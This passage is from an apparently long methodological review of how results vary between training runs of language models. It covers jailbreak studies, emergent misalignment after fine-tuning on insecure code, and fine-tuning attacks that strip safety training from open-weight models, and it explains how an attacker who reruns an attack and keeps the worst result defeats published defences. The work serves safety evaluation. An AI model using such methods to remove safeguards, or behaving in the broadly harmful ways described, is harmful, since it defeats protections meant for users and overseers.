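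The compute required is also a weak justification for reporting one run at this scale. By Cagnasso and colleagues' timings, their method trains the 134-million-parameter model in about an hour and a half on eight GPUs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained three 3.1-billion-parameter models per configuration, though each run needed about 1,100 times as much compute, assuming compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens. A run in *Alignment Pretraining* needed about ten times as much compute as one of those, so the comparison weakens Tice and colleagues' justification less.

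Cagnasso and colleagues help readers judge their results by citing an earlier study from the same group, of a method called GASLoC. In that study, four seeds of the 134-million-parameter model gave a standard deviation in loss of at most 0.011. At that level of variation, 95% of the differences between two runs of one method would be below about 0.03. The table lists the reported losses for comparison. Lower is better, and the GASLoC column is for that method's stronger variant.

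| Copies training in parallel | SPICE | GASLoC | Advantage of SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.19 | 3.19 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 3.19 | 3.21 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 3.20 | 3.24 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 3.21 | 3.31 | 0.10 |
| 128 | 3.23 | 3.37 | 0.14 |

The advantage with 16 copies could be luck. The advantages with 64 and 128 copies are far too large to be luck unless the spread between runs grows a lot with the number of copies. The earlier study doesn't test this because all its runs used 16 copies. For the 551-million-parameter model, the two methods differ by no more than 0.01 at 8 and 16 copies, and the advantage at 32 copies is 0.03, right at the limit of what luck could explain. The paper's central claim, that the method holds up better as the number of copies increases, still stands for the small model but is less certain for the larger one.

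Hu, Zhang and colleagues' per-seed results show what a single run would have missed. With the smallest model and the shortest training, keeping rows at right angles in groups of eight changed the loss by +2.1, −1.8 and +2.2 milli-loss on the three seeds. A team that ran only the second seed would have reported a small improvement. With groups of 32, the loss rose by 4.4, 4.8 and 6.4, so any one seed would have given the right direction. At 1.3 billion parameters, one configuration with groups of 1,024 trained normally on two seeds but diverged (training broke down) on the third, which was the seed they used for tuning. A single run would have made the configuration look unusable on that seed and would have missed the problem on either of the others.

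Even this study has only one seed for its longest run of the smallest model and for each cell of the POET comparison. The baseline change in the POET comparison is so large that repeats would add little to that finding, but they would be more useful for checking the remaining 9-point advantage.

### Convention

Cagnasso and colleagues also cite five other pretraining papers that report single seeds. Hu, Zhang and colleagues agree that independent repeats are uncommon in comparisons of this size and give two examples with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. This description of the field seems accurate.

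Convention is the weakest of the four justifications. It shows what reviewers have accepted, and if the accepted practice produces false differences, more papers that follow it will produce more of them. The precedents are also narrower than the practice they are meant to support. Cagnasso and colleagues describe two of the five as reporting single seeds "at selected model scales", but they used one seed at every scale, including the smallest. The earlier GASLoC study, which shares authors with *SPICE*, used four seeds at that size. Single runs aren't a universal convention in safety research either. Hu, Hu and colleagues used three seeds per main condition in their backdoor experiments, at up to 4 billion parameters.

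### What the NeurIPS checklist requires

Conferences have some power to change such conventions. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, introduced a checklist that authors complete when they submit a paper. One question was whether they had reported error bars, for example, over random seeds after running an experiment several times. Later editions broaden the question to whether the paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Under the accompanying guidelines, authors should name the source of variability that the bars capture, such as the split between training and test data, the initial weights or the whole run.

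Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and the checklist's own example of a justification is that error bars would be too computationally expensive. Authors with one run per condition can also answer "yes" if they report error bars over prompts and name prompts as the source of variation. Readers could not tell from that answer that the main comparison rests on two training runs.

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has objected to the growth of statistical requirements in the field. The single-run papers give some reason to sympathize with that view. An author can satisfy a rule about error bars with whichever interval is easiest to produce, and a narrow interval over prompts may make a result look more certain than no interval would. This counts against asking for more error bars of any kind, but not against asking authors to state which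 variation their error bars leave out. Such a statement needs no compute, and readers can't always work out the same information from the plots.

For *Alignment Pretraining*, a sufficient disclosure would fit into one sentence:

> We pretrained one model per data condition. Our error bars cover eight prompt formats for each fixed model and exclude variation between training runs. We did not measure the standard deviation between runs, and our claim that filtering reduces misalignment assumes it is below about 5 points.

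## How much benchmark scores vary between pretraining runs

Tice and colleagues defend their single runs partly by saying that training is stable across seeds, but this is true of only some measurements. When a team repeats a pretraining run, the loss and the average over many benchmarks barely change. But the score on one short benchmark can move by several points, and occasionally a whole run goes wrong.

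### Fifty small models

The main evidence for stability comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained 45 new models, using nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the existing Pythia models, this makes ten runs per size, all on the same corpus of 300 billion tokens. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Training followed a similar course across seeds, and van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language modelling is "largely stable".

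The study plots accuracy as medians and interquartile ranges instead of listing standard deviations in points, so it gives no ready figure for $\sigma_a$. An interquartile range also leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, so with ten seeds, two failed runs would hardly show.

Van der Wal and colleagues took four tasks on which every model scored above chance and looked for final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for that model size. Only two of the 50 models had such scores, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Both had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) and sharp drops in accuracy. On a scale where the ten models of that size have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the values fitted to their average scores are −2.8 for seed 4, −0.6 for seed 3 and between 0.3 and 0.5 for the other eight. Seed 4 alone therefore accounts for about four fifths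 of the variance at this size. A single standard deviation describes such a group badly because it greatly overstates the spread of the eight normal runs and gives little idea of how bad the worst run was.

Stable accuracy also doesn't mean stable answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as for guesses among four options, two models with that value give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Their total scores can still be nearly equal, because the questions that one model gains and the other loses mostly cancel out.

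### Larger swings at 1.3 billion parameters

*Physics of Language Models* reports that across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and 1 to 3 points on similar tests. When the model had to write out an answer, scores varied by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, two tests of retrieving facts from documents. The variation was about as large when only the initial weights changed. The paper concludes that most comparisons between architectures at this scale are statistically meaningless, because many published improvements are only about 2 points.

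Some of the conflict with *PolyPythias* comes from how the two studies report spread. If the swings are gaps between the best and worst seed, they overstate the typical deviation, because the highest and lowest of eight draws from a normal distribution are 2.85 standard deviations apart on average. The 4-point swing on LAMBADA would then correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the 9-point swing on FDA to about 3.2. *PolyPythias* reports interquartile ranges, which cover only 1.35 standard deviations, so the same scatter would look about half as wide there.

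The rest comes from what the studies measured. *Physics of Language Models* also found that HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene) and perplexity, a transformation of the loss, were relatively stable. On several harder tests, including ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, all the models in *PolyPythias* scored at the level of guessing, so there was no learned skill that could vary between seeds.

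### Why loss is steadier than accuracy

Kim and colleagues made the clearest measurement of loss. They trained 300-million-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens, repeated many times. For each source of randomness, they trained five models.

| What the seed changed | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

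The study's fitted curve puts the loss of such a model at about 3.6, so the spread is roughly 0.2% of that. The spread is also close to the upper limit of 0.011 that the GASLoC study, cited in *SPICE*, reported for models less than half the size.

If initial weights and data order contributed separately, their variances would add, and changing both would give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0076^2 + 0.0072^2}$, or 0.0105. The measured value is 0.0082. Kim and colleagues argue that one small disturbance already causes most of the variance, so a second adds little. Five models per condition are too few to establish this, because the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from five values runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and 0.0105 lies well inside it. Stronger support comes from the earlier experiments in which tiny disturbances produced nearly the full spread.

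Kim and colleagues computed the loss over 4 million tokens. A slightly different model assigns slightly different probabilities to those tokens, so the loss changes only slightly. Accuracy can jump, because when a model gives two answers almost equal probability, a tiny change can flip its choice and shift the score by a whole question, which is one percentage point on a 100-question test.

Madaan and colleagues found this variation among ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. The table gives the standard deviation of the final models' scores. Two runs of this recipe would differ by no more than the figure in the last column 95% of the time.

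| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | 95% of gaps below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 points | 0.3 points |
| MMLU, cloze format (exam questions) | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| MMLU, standard format | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 1,954 | 46.7% | 0.51 | 1.4 |
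| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| AGIEval (admission exams) | 2,546 | 23.4% | 0.93 | 2.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 4.8 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 5.7 |

These values come from only ten runs, so the true standard deviations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times as large. Even with that uncertainty, COPA's scores clearly vary more than HellaSwag's. COPA has a hundredth as many questions, which would make its standard deviation ten times as large if answers flipped independently. The measured standard deviation is 17 times as large. Most of the difference therefore comes from the length of the test, and adding more questions of the same kind would remove most of the noise on COPA.

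The answer format also affects how much scores vary. In the standard version of MMLU the model picks a letter, and in the cloze version researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the text of each option. The standard deviation is four times as large in the letter format, even though the questions are identical. Models at this stage were still guessing in the letter format, where chance is 25%. Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze format for comparing pretraining choices.

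Scores on a benchmark with many items can still vary between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences before they see ordinary text. Without the warm-up, three seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of benchmarks. With it, they gained 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so any one seed would have given the right answer. On BLiMP, a grammar test with tens of thousands of sentence pairs, scores without the warm-up varied by 1.6 points, and the estimated effect of the warm-up ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a team with one seed could have reported that it either harms or improves grammar. Models probably get many of the pairs that test the same rule right or wrong together, which would leave the test with fewer independent items than its length suggests.

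Madaan and colleagues suggest replacing accuracy with the probability that the model assigns to the answer. On COPA, this raises the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation from 39 to 662. The published ratios greatly overstate the benefit, because a model that knows nothing would get 50% on either COPA measure and only the part above 50% reflects skill. With the chance level subtracted, the ratio rises from about 14 to about 46, and on HellaSwag the same correction makes accuracy the better measure. Using the probability still helps on some short tests.

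A benchmark is useful for comparing training recipes only if scores differ more between recipes than between runs of the same recipe, so low noise isn't enough by itself. *Signal and Noise* compared 1-billion-parameter models trained on 25 different corpora and found that their HellaSwag scores were steady but close together.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained throughout on synthetic documents scored 11 points lower on ARC Easy than the unfiltered model. The paper leaves open whether this drop was due to chance, and Madaan and colleagues' figures also help here. They found a standard deviation of 0.87 points between runs on ARC-Challenge, which is shorter and harder. If ARC Easy scores vary by the same amount, the drop is about nine times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs. Chance is then a poor explanation, unless post-training added a lot of noise.

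The 95% confidence interval over prompts is sometimes narrower than the spread between runs. Madaan and colleagues describe the standard deviation between runs as generally well below that interval, but this compares one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. When the standard deviations (here averaged over all checkpoints) are also multiplied by 1.96, the spread between runs is wider than the interval on five of the 14 tests. On Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the spread is 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 for the interval.

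### From 410 million parameters to several billion

The largest models in *PolyPythias* have 410 million parameters, so a team that cites it for a 7-billion-parameter model is extrapolating by a factor of 17 in size. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to compute. Within the range they tested, they tracked how the models represent grammar and meaning during training, and the curves for different sizes correlated at 0.94 to 0.99. These correlations show that models of different sizes develop similarly on average, but extrapolating to larger models also requires the spread around that average to carry over.

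On ordinary benchmarks, the variation between pretraining runs seems to stay about the same from 1.3 billion to 7 billion parameters. Based on Madaan and colleagues' standard deviations, the scores of eight of their runs would typically span 1.1 points on PIQA, 1.5 on SIQA and 2.5 on ARC-Challenge. All three are within the 1 to 3 points that *Physics of Language Models* reports for its smaller models, and HellaSwag scores vary little in both studies. Madaan and colleagues found that the spread stayed fairly constant as scores improved, and they suggest that their estimates may apply to models trained for longer. They kept the data order fixed, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this probably makes little difference to the spread.

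The inference is much weaker for skills that the smaller models don't have. If ten models all fail at a task, their agreement is no evidence of how much larger models will differ once some of them begin to succeed. Baherwani and colleagues found that, at model sizes where a skill was just appearing, some seeds succeeded and others failed. The same could happen at larger scale. Madaan and colleagues' own 13-billion-parameter model scored at chance on the standard version of MMLU for a long time, then jumped at around 800 billion tokens. They trained it once, so nobody knows whether another seed would have jumped at the same point. If not, two runs stopped near the jump could differ by many points, and the ten 7-billion-parameter runs would not have revealed this because they ended at 210 billion tokens.

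It is also unclear how often larger models' training runs fail. Both outliers in *PolyPythias* were among its ten largest models, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time if model size made no difference to the risk. This is only weak evidence that size matters, and the cause may be a training setting that happened to suit the smaller models better, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models train more reliably. The small standard deviations at 7 billion parameters show that none of those ten runs failed badly, but ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Even at the rate seen at 410 million parameters, two in ten, a set of ten runs would include no failures about 11% of the time.

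Small samples of runs usually miss rare failures. If one run in 20 fails, there is an 86% chance that three runs all look normal and a 60% chance that ten do. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Until a failure appears, the estimated standard deviation is far too small. In a fine-tuning example from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three seeds of one configuration scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but it would be 0.14 without the 68.7.

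A team with a single run has some protection, because it can see a loss spike during training and investigate before publishing. Catching such a run early is harder. In *PolyPythias*, the weight statistics of the two outlier runs diverged from those of the normal runs well before their scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues could predict final performance reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when a team would already have used 84% of the compute.

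## How much safety behaviour varies between training runs

Refusals of harmful requests vary more between training runs than scores on most ordinary benchmarks. Neither PolyPythias nor Madaan and colleagues' study could show this, because both used base models, which had not been trained to refuse. Chang and colleagues gave identical safety training to base models from repeated pretraining runs, and found that the set of jailbreaks that work differs almost as much between two pretraining runs on the same data as between two runs on different data.

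### How the jailbreak study works

Chang and colleagues started from the 75 DataDecide base models with 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 data recipes. They post-trained every base model with two seeds, which gave 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, about 9.6 million answers in total. The automatic judge labelled the answers, which gave each model a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt.

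The study compares two profiles by their correlation, which is 1 if the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt and 0 if they are unrelated. With only 20 answers per prompt the rates are imprecise, and even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues therefore divide the measured correlation $r$ by a term for this noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

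Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two profiles, meaning how strongly each would correlate with a second profile from 20 fresh answers by the same model. The estimate of each reliability comes from splitting a model's answers into two halves, correlating the halves to get $h$, and computing $2h/(1+h)$, because a profile from 20 answers is more reliable than one from 10. If both reliabilities were 0.95, two identical models would have a measured correlation of about 0.95 and a corrected one of 1.

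### Which prompts break a model

The table compares three kinds of pairs on four measures. "Strength kept" is the partner's non-refusal rate as a share of the first model's, measured on the tenth of prompts that broke the first model most often. "Reliable prompts kept" is the share of prompts breaking the first model at least nine times in ten that also broke the partner that often. For "leads reversed", Chang and colleagues took two attack templates, one of which succeeded 10 to 20 points more often than the other on the first model, and checked whether the weaker one did better on the partner.

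| Pair of models | Corrected correlation | Strength kept | Reliable prompts kept | Leads reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model, new post-training seed | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Same data, new pretraining run | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Different data, new pretraining run | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% | 26.6% |

On every measure, most of the change comes with the new pretraining run, and using different data adds little. The correlations were in the same order in all 25 recipes.

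The correlations also give a rough division of the variance. Suppose a model's rate on a prompt is the sum of four unrelated parts, from the prompt itself, the data recipe, the pretraining run and the post-training run. If all models' rates are about equally spread out, the correlation between two models is the share of the prompt-to-prompt variance that comes from the parts they have in common. About 78% of the variance is then common to all the models, because some prompts are better jailbreaks than others. The recipe adds 3%, the pretraining run 17% and the post-training seed under 2%.

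The recipe's small share of the variation applies to these 25 recipes, which differ in source, filtering and deduplication. A corpus built to change behaviour, like the synthetic documents about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*, could have a much larger effect.

Much of the difference between runs is in how they respond to particular combinations of attack and request. In 1,212 of the prompts, one of 91 templates wraps one of 300 harmful requests, so Chang and colleagues could estimate for each model how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse. After they removed those two effects, the gap in correlation between pairs of models that share a base model and pairs that share only their data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Two runs may largely agree on which templates are strong and still differ on which requests each template gets them to answer.

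The best template stays the same in only 27% of pairs of pretraining runs, which makes the runs look more different than they are. Chang and colleagues scored each template on 5 to 24 prompts, so a small change can reorder templates that are nearly tied at the top. The prompts that worked best on one run kept 93% of their strength on another, so a red team that collects many strong attacks on one model can expect most of them to work on the next run. It can't expect their ranking to hold, since even leads of more than 20 points reverse on another run 8.9% of the time.

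The profile is also distinctive enough to identify the run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and looked for its closest match among the models with the other post-training seed. They found the right run all 75 times, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. The same method identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run in 24 of 50 attempts.

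### How often a model breaks

The data matter much more for the average non-refusal rate over all the jailbreak prompts. Chang and colleagues corrected this average for the judge's errors and split its variance across the 150 models into three sources. The recipe accounts for 49% of the variance (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run within a recipe for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals overlap so much that the pretraining run could matter more than the recipe.

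These shares give estimates of $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, the typical effects of the pretraining and post-training runs. On the judge's uncorrected scale, a single model's average typically lies 3.44 points from its recipe's mean. If the proportions are the same on that scale, $\sigma_a$ is about 2.7 points and $\sigma_b$ about 2.1. Post-training a single base model a second time would then reduce the error only from 3.4 to 3.1 points, and further post-training runs could not bring it below 2.7. With three base models, each post-trained once, the error falls to 1.99 points, which should make reversed rankings rarer than the 23.4% found with one model per recipe.

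A pretraining effect of 2.7 points is large for a test of this length. In Madaan and colleagues' figures above, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.93 points on benchmarks with more than a thousand questions. Their models were seven times as large, which may explain part of the difference. But if a new run changed each of the 3,212 rates independently, the changes would nearly cancel out, and the average would move by less than a point. So either some runs produce models that are generally more compliant, or many prompts, which share templates and requests, shift together.

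### Running the same seed again

Repeating a pretraining run with its original seed does not reproduce the original model's behaviour. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with the same seed, code and data, then post-trained each new base model with four seeds. Models from different pretraining runs with this seed correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same recipe, the average was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that share a base model, so repeating the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. Sharing only the data order or only the initial weights had no detectable effect.

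Even the gain of 0.030 is uncertain. Its interval, from 0.021 to 0.040, accounts for variation in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of base models, and each group has only three pairs of runs. All three same-seed pairs (0.839 to 0.851) lie above all three pairs with different seeds (0.793 to 0.833), which is some evidence that the gain is real. This evidence is weaker than three independent comparisons would provide, because each run appears in two of its group's three pairs.

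A laboratory that retrains a model from a published seed gets one with substantially different weak points, so a published seed is a poor substitute for published weights. For the same reason, using the same seed for the treated and untreated pretraining runs removes little of the chance variation between them. When counting repeats, a team can treat two full runs from one seed almost like two runs from different seeds.

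### How far the jailbreak results extend

The largest models in the study have 1 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the comparison on models as large as those companies deploy. Chang and colleagues tested only one recipe at all three sizes. For that recipe, the gap in correlation between a new post-training seed and a new pretraining run was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Each size had only three pretraining runs, so the smaller gap at 1 billion isn't evidence that the gap shrinks as models grow, and these figures can't be used to forecast the gap in models a hundred times larger.

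All the models also come from one family and went through similar post-training. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for three of the base models and got almost the same gap, 0.178 instead of 0.175, so the result doesn't depend on one set of refusal examples. They did not use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward), which many developers add at the end. They also cite work on BERT, an older family of models, in which a new fine-tuning seed changed the answers on ordinary tasks more than a new pretraining seed did, the reverse of the order they found.

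Judge errors could inflate the gap, because models that share a base model give very similar answers, which the judge may mislabel in the same way. Two of the researchers checked this by labelling 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written them. The gap on those answers was 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's, neither corrected for noise. The difference between runs is probably real, but its size is less certain than the main results suggest.

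### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so more teams have repeated it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two question-and-answer datasets with no safety-related content. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each saved version fulfilled.

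Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every combination, so a single run would have shown the direction of the effect correctly. The size of the increase varied more between runs. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

The expected range across five seeds is 2.33 standard deviations, so a nine-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. This is an upper estimate, because Fraser and colleagues chose the widest of many ranges. It also includes up to 2 points of standard deviation from sampling the answers. Fraser and colleagues found that repeated measurements of one unchanged model could differ enough to affect a researcher's interpretation. The remaining variation, due to the seed, is of the same order as the 2.1 points estimated above for Chang and colleagues' post-training runs.

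This variation can hide smaller effects. The Llama models were on average more harmful when they sampled their answers than when they always chose the most likely word, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one model might have concluded the opposite.

Fraser and colleagues want reviewers to weigh five models with one training run each against one model with five runs. Their own costs show that a team can often afford both when fine-tuning. One run on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service cost them between 17 and 38 US dollars.

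### Emergent misalignment on two seeds

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour in a model after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the result on GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with two seeds each.

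They fine-tuned every model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and had each version complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times. Another model rated each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the difference between the average ratings of the secure-code and insecure-code versions, so it excludes any damage that fine-tuning on code does in general. The table lists the five models with a statistically significant effect (marked with an asterisk) on at least one seed.

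| Model | Parameters | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.7 |

The other seven models showed no significant effect on either seed. (The paper's text gives the number as six, but its table lists seven.) Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment consistent only if the effect is significant on both seeds, which was true of 2 of the 12 models. A study using only seed 100 would also have reported the effect in 2 of the 12, and one using only seed 200 would have reported it in 5.

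The count of two depends partly on the classification rule. If a real effect has a 70% chance of reaching significance on each seed, it reaches significance on both only 49% of the time. Small differences can also change the classification. On seed 100, the effect was 1.02 for Qwen3-235B and 0.99 for Llama-3.1-70B, but only the first was significant. Qwen3-235B counts as consistent, yet its average effect over both seeds was smaller than those of Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base.

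For the same reason, the finding that consistent misalignment occurs only above 200 billion parameters is weak evidence for a threshold at that size. The correlation between model size and average effect (0.67) better supports the view that larger models are more susceptible, because it doesn't depend on whether each model's effect passes a significance cut-off.

For the five models in the table, the differences between seeds correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.7 rating points, including evaluation noise. One seed is therefore enough to detect an effect of 3 or 4 points, but not an effect of 1 point. The largest difference between seeds, 1.36 points, was in DeepSeek-V3.1, but its effect was so strong that the difference didn't change its classification.

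Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping fine-tuning before the misalignment appears, but the last safe checkpoint can also vary between seeds. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it came at step 8 of 40 on both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 on one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and at step 12 on the other, when it had learned 75%. A developer who reused the first seed's stopping point on the second would have trained twice as long as was safe. The method works only if the developer tests the checkpoints of each new run.

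In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a problem in their own data that repeating the runs would not have caught. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return in the last stage. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misbehave again. Every seed would have used the same mismatched answers, so even perfect agreement between seeds would have supported the wrong conclusion.

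### Differences that appear only after further training

Two models with equal safety scores can respond differently to the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model, already trained on 49 billion tokens, in six branches. Each branch received 500 million more tokens, an increase of about 1%, from a different source such as web text, mathematics or texts about safety. All six then went through the same post-training, first on example conversations, including refusals, and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

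After training on the example conversations, the branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction-following and capability. Training on the pairs of answers, which rewarded helpfulness, then lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 points in the branch with web text and 24.0 points in the branch with safety texts. When Lu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, the rate fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, although both branches learned the arithmetic equally well.

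Estimating run-to-run variation from an intermediate model may understate the variation in the final one. If Lu and colleagues had measured the spread after the first stage, they would have found almost none and might have expected little at the end. They varied the data and not the seed, so they did not show that two ordinary runs can have such hidden differences. Their result makes it a real possibility, though, so it is safest to measure the spread on the final model.

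Lu and colleagues report that safety texts gave 8.2 points of protection in the first experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.9 over three seeds. The seeds cover only post-training and evaluation, so the 0.9 leaves out any chance variation from pretraining the branches.

Luck in a single branch is an unlikely explanation, because the same pattern appears in separately trained models. Lu and colleagues trained two further branches on the same web and safety texts in opposite orders, and the branch trained on the safety texts last lost between 10 and 19 points less on each of three tests. In a model from the Pythia family, the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch lost 10.5.

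The effect is much less certain later in pretraining. When the branches split off after 504 billion tokens, the final texts made up only 0.1% of the training, and the protection was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5 points. The protection may well fade as the share of safety texts shrinks, and a control with shorter final windows supports this, but the 3.0-point result alone is compatible with both no effect and the full effect. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, so part of the protection it kept was a general tendency to refuse.

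### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune its refusals away. Several groups have proposed defences meant to survive this. To test one, researchers fine-tune the defended model as an attacker would and measure how harmful it becomes, so each attack is a training run with its own random choices.

A security claim should be based on the most harmful run, not the average, because an attacker can repeat the fine-tuning and keep the most harmful result. If each run of an attack has a 20% chance of success, a test with a single run will miss it 80% of the time, while an attacker who makes five attempts has a $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, chance of succeeding at least once.

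Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025, first circulated in 2024) found this problem in the tests of two defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. One was RepNoise, which its developers had tested without shuffling the attacker's training data, leaving out one source of randomness. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published result with the same code and settings, then turned on shuffling and ran each attack with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates (step sizes) in the original main evaluation, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as a model without the defence.

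*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the other defence, TAR, and described it as the first method to prove robust under the rigorous attacks that the paper considered. It tested 28 attacks, mostly variants of fine-tuning with different settings, but did not repeat them. Qi and colleagues reran three of them on the published model with five seeds each, and report that changing the seed was enough to make this defence fail too, a weakness that the original tests had missed despite their breadth.

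Qi and colleagues tested published models and did not retrain the defences. This is enough to support their conclusion, but it does not show whether another training run of the same defence would have produced a more robust model.

A newer benchmark, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), addresses the worst case by searching over settings. The researchers tested 21 open models against nine ways of removing safeguards. For each model and nearly every attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and reported the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a capability test. This limit excludes models that answer every request but have become too incompetent to help anyone. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one attack.

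The trials vary settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps, but the published search space doesn't include the seed. A search over 40 runs still captures some of the seed's effect, because each run has its own random variation and taking the maximum favours lucky runs. Taking the maximum is acceptable for showing that a model is vulnerable. But as with tuning on one seed, it overstates what the winning settings would usually achieve, by about 2.2 standard deviations if all 40 settings were equally good.

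Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, with one defended model for each combination, and none withstood the full set of attacks. That conclusion doesn't need more seeds, but ranking the defences might. Four of them ended within 0.04 of the undefended version on two of the models, too close to rank without knowing the spread between runs. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. To find out whether the 0.06 reduction is a real but limited benefit, someone would have to train the defence again on that model and repeat the search.

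## Estimating variation without a second full training run

A team that can't afford a second full training run can still repeat the cheaper parts of its experiment. In the equation for a model's score, $y = \mu + a + b + e$, the team can use these repeats to estimate the evaluation noise $e$, the post-training effect $b$, and the part of the pretraining effect $a$ that arises late in the run. The repeats can expose an unreliable result, but they don't measure the rest of $a$, so a result that holds in all of them may still fail to hold in a new pretraining run.

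### Repeated answers and reworded prompts

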